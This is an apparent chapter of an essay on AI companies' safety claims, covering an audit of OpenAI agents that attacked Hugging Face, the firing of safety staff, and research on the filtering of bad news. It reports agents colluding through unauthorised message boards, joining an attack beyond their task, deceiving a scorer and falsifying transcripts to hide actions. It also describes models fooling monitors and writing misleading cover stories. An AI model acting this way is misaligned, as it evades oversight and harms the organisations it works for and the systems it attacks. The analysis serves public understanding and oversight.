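OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three auditors spent six days at OpenAI's offices, instead of the planned two, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

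The auditors first worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection was good for studying the agents that broke in, but it could miss others that had only talked about it. After the auditors pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the auditors had about 1,300 in all.

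OpenAI also set limits:

- The audit covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period.
- It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the way OpenAI had investigated.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report.
- The published report could quote the agents' raw reasoning only thirty times, though the private version had over a hundred such extracts.

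The auditors said that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) complained that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. This is broadly right, though OpenAI gave the auditors more data when they asked, and the auditors described the company as very forthcoming. The office also cited nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since discovered, as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Any posts from outside the agreed dates would show how much those dates left out, without contradicting the audit.

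The exclusion of OpenAI's investigation matters most for judging the company's public statements. The auditors could study what the agents did in July, but not who at OpenAI knew about the message board in May or how those people responded, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

The audit also had weaknesses. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for three people to read, so the auditors had AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The auditors caught several mistakes by the agents, expected that there were more, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting auditors in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but the report's tone may be gentler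 as a result.

### What the audit confirmed, corrected and added

| Question | OpenAI's account | The auditors' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol agents | Confirmed, at about 95% and 5% |
| How many agents took part? | Agents worked together through a shared message board | About 1,200 used the main board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
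| What were they after? | Looking up solutions was a "primary driver" | Mostly information about how the test was scored, not the answers |
| When did the message boards begin? | 12 May, during training | Outside the audit, but several OpenAI researchers said at least May |
| When did OpenAI's leaders understand the problem? | After the intrusion | Not investigated |

The audit's new finding was the number of agents involved, roughly 700. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed only one or two were involved. But OpenAI had described the agents' collaboration at Black Hat three weeks earlier, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted.

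OpenAI and the auditors differ less over motive than the table suggests. OpenAI also reported that many agents already had the answer they needed and kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it. The auditors gave this explanation more weight. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

The auditors also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments in hiding what they had done. All the cases the auditors found were minor and easy to spot, but an audit of AI agents depends on records that the agents may be able to change. By 19 July the agents had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems that they could have edited the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The auditors thought it unlikely that the agents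 had altered it significantly, but couldn't rule it out.

### The dismissals in parallel

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the audit, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers both the letter and the company's statements.

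OpenAI said that an investigation had found all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the violations.

| Employee | Employee's account of the dismissal | Employee's defence | Records that could help settle it |
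|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, in speech but not in writing, that it was over how he had communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" | His messages to METR and the rules he was working under |
| Wang | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act on her request to remove it | The IT request and a log of what she opened |
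| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests | He had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it | The material, the list of recipients and OpenAI's sharing policy |

OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face, but it did not deny a link either. If Korbak's account is accurate, the company privately gave him a reason that it has left out of its public explanation.

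Both sides could still be partly right. Suppose OpenAI's rules required a lawyer to approve every file sent to METR, and Korbak sent one without approval because the auditors were leaving that evening. He would have broken a rule on sensitive information while doing his job. Whether firing him was reasonable would depend on what was in the file, whether his managers knew, and whether colleagues had done the same without punishment.

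Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute. Wang's explanation should be the easiest to check, because IT departments normally keep such requests, but OpenAI holds the records and may have good reasons to keep personnel files private. The researchers' claim about OpenAI's motives is an inference, and nothing they have made public shows an executive deciding to remove them because of their views. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar unresolved dispute.

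### What the three asked for

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling the company's open culture, and urged OpenAI to let staff disagree openly about safety. They also asked it to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. They feared OpenAI would use their firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

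Their remaining request was that OpenAI preserve its ability to monitor new models. The Information had reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model was raising security concerns. The three denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the publication.

Monitoring often relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives an example of why this matters. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

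The Hugging Face audit also depended on the agents' reasoning being readable. From it, the auditors learned that some agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, which would be hard to tell from a list of actions. If a later model's reasoning were unreadable, auditors with the same access would learn much less.

### Why an audit needs candid staff

Auditors can ask only for records they know about. Suppose an auditor requests the agents' messages and receives the main log, but an engineer knows of a second log on another server. She will probably mention it if she feels safe. If a colleague has just lost his job over how he spoke to auditors, she may answer only the question she was asked, and the auditor would then publish an accurate report on the first log without realising that anything was missing.

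The Hugging Face audit relied on this kind of help. OpenAI researchers explained how the company had put the data together, and one of them helped the auditors examine 18.8 million entries outside the data they worked with directly. Several researchers said that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period the auditors were allowed to study. Another pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they obeyed one another. The auditors published this suggestion but couldn't pursue it because it was outside their scope. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its own account.

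The dismissals could discourage such conversations even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. Staff know that the company punished someone for mishandling information and that Korbak attributes his dismissal to his dealings with METR. They don't know exactly what he did wrong, so a cautious employee would stay well away from anything similar.

OpenAI does need rules about what staff share. Its auditors saw raw reasoning from an unreleased model, and a careless disclosure could reveal trade secrets or security flaws. OpenAI could protect this information and still let staff speak to auditors by publishing a clear rule on what they may say, including how to report that a colleague or manager has withheld something. The right-to-warn letter asked for a confidential route to an independent organisation, and an auditor on the premises could provide one.

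### From employee-level access to a pilot

Before the incident, OpenAI had said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, where it would mainly protect the company's reputation.

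OpenAI kept working with METR, although the three researchers had feared it would not. On 16 November it named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations in a pilot programme of embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, disputes and discussions with employees.

However, the access appears much more restricted than Altman had promised. Many safety researchers said the programme fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the pilot did not meet the September pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord,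 and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met the Accord's terms.

Altman had similarly loosened OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment. This time OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, so it may still expand the assessors' access. One sign of that would be METR being able to choose its own dates and speak privately to any employee after the next incident.

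The intrusion does not meet the four conditions for a gap. The May observation was internal and roughly dated, but it contradicts no known public claim from that time, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board. Both sides of the dismissal dispute made dated statements about whether safety was the reason. But the researchers published their statements first, so they were not private doubts, and OpenAI's explanation for the dismissals is not a safety claim. No record has surfaced of any of the three privately disbelieving a particular public claim about monitoring Astra while they worked at OpenAI.

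## The Coxon resignation and company leaders who share the doubts

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, about three weeks before news of OpenAI's dismissals broke. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly said Coxon was correct. Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed with Coxon.

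This case fits the Afghan pattern least well, because the doubts are hardly private. American commanders told the public the war was going well, but AI company leaders have repeatedly said in public that the technology they are building might kill everyone.

### What Coxon said, and what he had seen

Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He announced his departure in seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread, reports that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

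He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. Nolan reported that he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway, because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

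One of his posts is much closer to the accusation in the Afghanistan Papers. He wrote that executives choose careful words for the press so that they seem reasonable, and "express fear privately". If so, their public words differ from their private beliefs. But as paddo quotes him, he names no executive and gives no date, so nobody can compare a specific private remark with a public one.

The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He was therefore calling the company's whole strategy irresponsible, not reporting a skipped test or a false system card. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, similarly noted that Coxon had not called either company's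 safety work fake, only inadequate for the pressure it was under.

His testimony gives a little support to one of Anthropic's public claims. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and he had seen no breach of that principle, though he was a hostile witness. But he told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and some critics say it was six weeks. He also worked on pretraining, so he might not have known if a safety team had dropped a test.

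His account is better evidence of the mood inside the companies. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he said that people discussed the big risks a couple of times a week wherever they worked, and more often in recent months.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but this could bias him in either direction, since raising an alarm could lower the value of the shares by leading to strict regulation or raise it by making AI sound all-powerful. The equity he gave up is better evidence of his sincerity. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) judged that Coxon was acting in good faith, though he thinks the fear of extinction is badly overblown.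 The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive ready when Coxon posted, which Lambert regarded as normal media planning.

### Agreement from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

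The 10% is a personal estimate, and such estimates are rough. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was about people losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and says that many staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch. If Lambert is right, Hubinger is mistaken, but his public statement is no less candid.

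Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful than his percentage, because he was describing the state of the work he leads. The same person can honestly hold that view and agree with Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which called that model "broadly well-aligned". Hubinger had already explained in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

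Anthropic's official response was more reassuring than Hubinger's. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, even if no company's safeguards are good enough. But a viewer who saw only that statement would not have learned that the person in charge of alignment science knew of no plan for the hardest part of the problem. Anyone who used X could read both responses on the same day, so this was at most a difference in emphasis.

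Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that existing methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Writing in a personal capacity, he also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, concern at AI companies grows with seniority, which is the reverse of upward bias. But this is one manager's impression, without a survey to support it.

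### Amodei's reply

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He wrote in the essay that companies had to slow the rate at which they made AI more capable, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the intrusion at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

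That forecast is unusually specific for a public warning, and readers will be able to check it by September 2027. A chief executive trying to hide his fears would be very unlikely to publish it.

Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thought current models could teach them a great deal, so he now wanted to slow down and believed that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He may be wrong about 2023 or about the present, but he said openly that his position had changed and explained why.

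His plan had three parts:

- outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed immediately to only the first of these. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger, but he said that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban.

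The blogger paddo was too harsh in concluding that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", since evaluators with real access could embarrass the company. Coxon himself called the essay "a substantial step" towards the kind of slowdown he wanted.

### A record of open warnings

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI gave a similar warning that July when it announced its Superalignment team.

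The warnings became longer and more frequent in 2026. In January Amodei published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warning of "real danger" from superhuman AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay that year, he likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In June Anthropic called for the leading developers to agree on a temporary global pause, or at least a slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

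On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that soon had 1,171 signatures. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

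According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. An employee who thought the current pace was fine could sign as a precaution, so we can't tell from the signatures how many people believed their company was already moving too fast.

The people who signed matter more here than how many there were. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The then-current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024 all did so anonymously, but two years later staff could sign a warning about AI by name alongside their own bosses.

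Most employees did not sign the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and the totals presumably include many people in jobs far from research. Not signing is poor evidence of disagreement, since people may have missed the letter, disliked its wording or preferred to stay out of politics.

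Altman's public position moved in the same direction after the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused training because of it. He then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call in September. Altman later praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

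Altman's sincerity is harder to judge than Amodei's. He had distanced himself from much of traditional AI safety earlier in the year, and several former colleagues had accused him under oath of misleading them. But nothing suggests that he was privately more or less frightened than he sounded.

Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a "preference cascade", according to paddo. In such a cascade, people who have kept a view private start to voice it once they see others do so. This may explain why so many employees spoke up that week. It explains their leaders' statements less well, because Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years, as another Axios *Behind the Curtain* column noted.

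### What could still be hidden

Company leaders who warn publicly about AI in general may still hide doubts about a particular model. Suppose a chief executive publishes an essay warning that AI may one day escape human control. That week she learns that her company's next model fooled its monitors in three of fifty tests, and she tells nobody outside the company. Her essay is honest, and readers may trust her more because of it, but they still don't know about the test results, which matter most.

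The best evidence of such doubts is Mills's account in Axios on 24 November 2026, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees did not believe the companies could release them safely. They also said that in internal tests the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

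The sources blamed two technical problems. The first arose from reinforcement learning, the part of training in which developers reward models for succeeding at tasks. More capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating, including by evading safety rules. The second was that the most advanced models showed less of the written reasoning that monitoring relies on, and sometimes produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

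Employees at more than one company also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. Others with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Coxon said that executives were more frightened in private than they sounded in public, while the employees in November said that executives were not frightened enough. If the employees are right, the executives may sincerely believe their more hopeful statements because they don't fully understand the problem, which would be closer to what happened in Kabul than to lying. Both accounts could be true, either of different executives or of a single executive who fears superintelligence in general but underestimates the danger of the model that the company hopes to sell next spring.

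Neither company denied that its employees were worried. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money. As an example, it said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

The report is hard to weigh because its sources are unnamed. Mills did not say how many of them worked at each company, and some worked at neither. The two companies had about 16,000 employees in total, according to the LinkedIn figures from July, so two dozen people would be less than 0.2% of the staff even if all of them worked there. They could still be right, because only a small group is likely to have tested the strongest models. But readers can't tell whether the person who called a model impossible to contain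 had run the test or heard about it from a colleague, or what proportion of the people who ran such tests would agree.

The allegation became broader as politicians repeated it. The next day, Senator Brian Schatz said that "the alarm is nearly universal" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Mills's original article had described "many" worried employees, who disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed.

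A more basic difficulty is that the employees were not contradicting any known safety claim. They said certain models were unsafe to release, and the companies had not released them. But if one of the companies releases such a model in 2027 with a system card that calls its risk very low, the views employees expressed in November will be private doubts, with a known date, about almost exactly that claim. The useful records would then be the results of the containment tests and the advice the testers gave before the release.

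### Words against actions

The Afghanistan Papers suggested that officials' public statements did not match their beliefs. Critics of AI leaders often complain instead that the leaders keep building a technology that they say, and apparently believe, could kill everyone.

A gap between what company leaders say and what they believe stays hidden until someone leaks a memo or testifies. The public can see a gap between what they say and what they do by comparing an executive's essay with the company's next product. This second gap may show hypocrisy, weakness or a reasonable response to a bad situation, but it does not show that anyone misled the public about the danger.

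Nolan reported that OpenAI told journalists on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The training had started on 28 August. On 6 September, Pachocki had published a blog post saying that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it down.

| Public statement in 2026 | Actions that fit it | Actions that fit it less well |
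|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September: companies must slow the pace of AI progress | Anthropic admitted outside evaluators and says it delayed one model's pretraining for security | Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and an outside group found that it was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before |
| Altman, July: developers may have to pace AI | He says OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI began training a much stronger model in late August |
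| Pachocki, September: racing towards self-improving AI is risky | He signed the July letter and proposed industry-wide limits | OpenAI's new model was already in training |

None of the actions in the last column flatly contradicts the statement beside it. Amodei and Pachocki wanted the whole industry to slow down, and neither had promised that his company would do so alone. OpenAI could also have been training its new model more slowly than it was able to. But someone who heard only the statements would probably expect more restraint than the companies have shown.

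Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei meant what he wrote, but argued that his concern mattered less to him than his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Others go further and suspect that the warnings are good for business.

### Would stopping alone help?

Amodei's defence is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the lead to less careful ones, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Anthropic had sounded much more open to a pause in June, though its proposal then depended on a global agreement.

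Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose there are two companies, one careful and one careless. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 5% if both slow down, and 22% if only the careful one slows down, because the careless one then wins. The careful company should therefore keep racing while it campaigns for an agreement that binds them both. Its leaders could say every day that the race is terribly dangerous without lying or acting against their beliefs.

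Amodei also thinks a careful company improves the others, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When researchers choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Embedded evaluators illustrate both the effect and its limits. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's promise, but OpenAI's pilot programme fell short of it.

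Mowshowitz (2026) gave the best answer to this defence in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race on both. The 22% in the invented example holds only if the careless company goes just as fast whatever the careful one does. If the careless company is racing partly because the careful one is ahead, it might slow down when the careful one does, and the chance might fall to 15%, which would make slowing down alone the safer choice.

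Amodei partly concedes this. He wrote that there is "a real tension", because the leading company has the most influence over the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also granted in a footnote that a company that isn't the leader can still pull others upward, though less powerfully. His argument therefore supports Anthropic staying close to the front more than it supports being first. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which is on Nathan Calvin's list of complaints.

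Which side is right depends on how strongly each company's speed affects the others, and nobody has a good measurement of that. Coxon offered a little evidence from inside when he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate how careless or close their competitors are, they will also exaggerate the danger of slowing down.

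The defence can also excuse almost anything. A company that must stay near the front needs more chips, more money and better products, so the same reasoning covers the share sale and each new model. Amodei did set a limit, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's admission does not meet that condition, because having no plan yet is different from believing that no plan is possible. A written threshold, something like Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause, would make Amodei's promise much easier to check.

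The evidence in this case meets the conditions about dates and what the speakers knew, but not the condition that the public claim and the private doubt concern the same proposition. Hubinger's doubts were public and don't contradict Anthropic's claims about its safeguards or its current models. The employees in the November report doubted models that neither company had called safe to release. In a post about executives who express fear privately, Coxon does allege a gap between public claims and private doubts, but no one can test the allegation without a name, a date and a quotation.

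## Incentives that bias safety reporting

Some of the employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 thought their executives had lost touch with how dangerous the newest models were. Research on organisations suggests this can happen without anyone lying, because people tend to soften bad news as they pass it up to their managers. But AI companies, their staff and the journalists who cover them also have reasons to make the technology sound more dangerous than it is.

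### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People hold back bad news even when it isn't their fault and nobody will punish them for passing it on. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in a 1970 experiment described in The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. While working on what they believed was a study comparing deodorants, participants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once because there was either very good or very bad news for him, depending on the version of the experiment. Lester then walked in, which gave them a chance to pass on the message.

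Nine participants gave the recipient the full message straight away when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. Participants with bad news more often told him to phone home without saying what kind of news it was, and they took longer to do it. The two groups reported feeling equally responsible for telling him.

People seem more likely to pass on a message when asked. According to Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a summary by psychology students at the University of Warwick, all but one of the participants passed on the message once Lester had prompted them. If that is right, an auditor who questions engineers may learn things they would not have volunteered.

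The effect also appears outside the laboratory, though less consistently. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers pretended to lose postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders posted more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Someone who posts a stranger's card never has to face the recipient, so dread of an awkward conversation can't be the whole explanation.

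In one experiment in Dibble's *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), women told another woman, either a friend or a stranger, her score on a test. They waited longer before giving a low score, and they questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. Anthropic showed a similar pattern when it followed up on a survey with only the five employees whose answers implied more risk.

Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to give bad news. In one experiment that The Decision Lab describes, people were slower to deliver bad results only when they thought they were visible to the recipient, which suggests that they were protecting their own image. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine knowing a close friend's exam result. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.4 out of 7 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed.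 By contrast with the first experiment, fear of upsetting the friend predicted this reluctance far better than fear of blame.

The remedy for biased safety reporting depends on its cause. An anonymous hotline should help an engineer who is afraid of her manager, but it does much less for one who can't bear to ruin a launch that her colleagues have worked on for a year.

### What each level of a hierarchy removes

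A chief executive usually hears about a test from someone who heard about it from someone else. Barndt (1981), in *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, reviewed experiments in which people played subordinates and supervisors. In one study, subordinates passed on 72% of the items that independent judges had marked as important. In the two experiments of another study, they passed on 63% and 77%. A supervisor could therefore miss about a quarter or more of the important information after a single step. Some of that loss was probably due to forgetfulness or poor judgement, so these figures don't measure how often people deliberately withhold bad news.

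Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani's review of earlier research, which The Decision Lab summarises, identified four ways subordinates distort the information they pass to their superiors. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of distortion | How it might happen at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeping | A team leader receives six test reports and forwards four |
| Summarising | A memo spends two pages on the tests a model passed and one line on the test it failed |
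| Withholding | A manager knows that a safeguard has a flaw and doesn't mention it |
| General distortion | "The monitor missed 3 attacks out of 50" becomes "the monitor works well" |

The data tampering that some insiders alleged in Afghanistan belongs in the last row of the table. Summarising is harder to object to, because somebody has to shorten the reports, but numbers are more likely to be kept than impressions. This may partly explain why good scores outweighed the testers' unease before OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users.

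AI executives may not know that their staff are withholding doubts about safety. In *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, Tourish and Robson surveyed 146 of the 3,500 staff at a European health care organisation and also held interviews and focus groups. Staff seldom gave senior managers informal feedback, and when they did, it was inaccurately positive. The managers overestimated how much feedback they received, were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted, and discouraged criticism. If AI executives are like these managers, some of them sincerely believe safety claims that their engineers would dispute.

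People can stay quiet because they feel they have no control over the outcome, not only because they are afraid. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) examined about 10,000 assessments of proposed innovations at a large consumer goods company. In some cases, managers in steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas up, although some economists had predicted that managers with more bosses above them would pass more up because somebody else would catch any mistakes. In a follow-up experiment, people became much less willing to pass ideas up when they felt they had no control over the outcome, while fear of criticism played a minor role.

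The finding concerns new product ideas, and an engineer may feel a duty to report a danger but not to propose a product. Still, it fits what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose requests for computing power were routinely refused, according to Fortune's sources. After enough refusals, a researcher might well stop asking, and she would then seem satisfied.

### An illustration with four levels

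Even modest filtering can make good news unreliable. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that half of 1,000 projects are going badly. Staff report bad news on 90% of those projects and, mistakenly, on 10% of the others. Each report then passes through four levels of management. Each level has a 20% chance of suppressing a report of bad news, in which case the executives hear good news. A report of bad news therefore has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of getting through all four levels.

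| | Projects going badly | Projects going well |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 500 |
| Staff report bad news | 450 | 50 |
| Bad news reaches the executives | 184 | 20 |
| Executives hear good news | 316 | 480 |

The executives hear good news about 796 projects, of which 316 (about 40%) are going badly. Without filtering, they would hear good news about 500, of which 50 (10%) are going badly. The first level alone raises the share from 10% to 23%, more than any other level does, so a company can't solve the problem just by having fewer managers.

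Of the 204 alarms that reach the executives, 184 (90%) are correct, the same proportion as among all the alarms the staff sent. An executive in this position should take an alarm seriously and be much more suspicious of a week without one.

Real managers choose which reports to suppress. They might be more likely to pass on a report of a possible catastrophe, because nobody wants to be the person who suppressed it, or less likely, like the officers in Kabul, who found small problems easier to raise than large ones. Executives who know about the filtering can allow for it, but a second reporting route that bypasses the managers is simpler. If an outside evaluator told the executives exactly what the staff had reported, the 40% would fall back to 10%.

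### NASA's two estimates

Safety claims rarely come with numbers that outsiders can compare with the engineers' own, but the space shuttle is an exception. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

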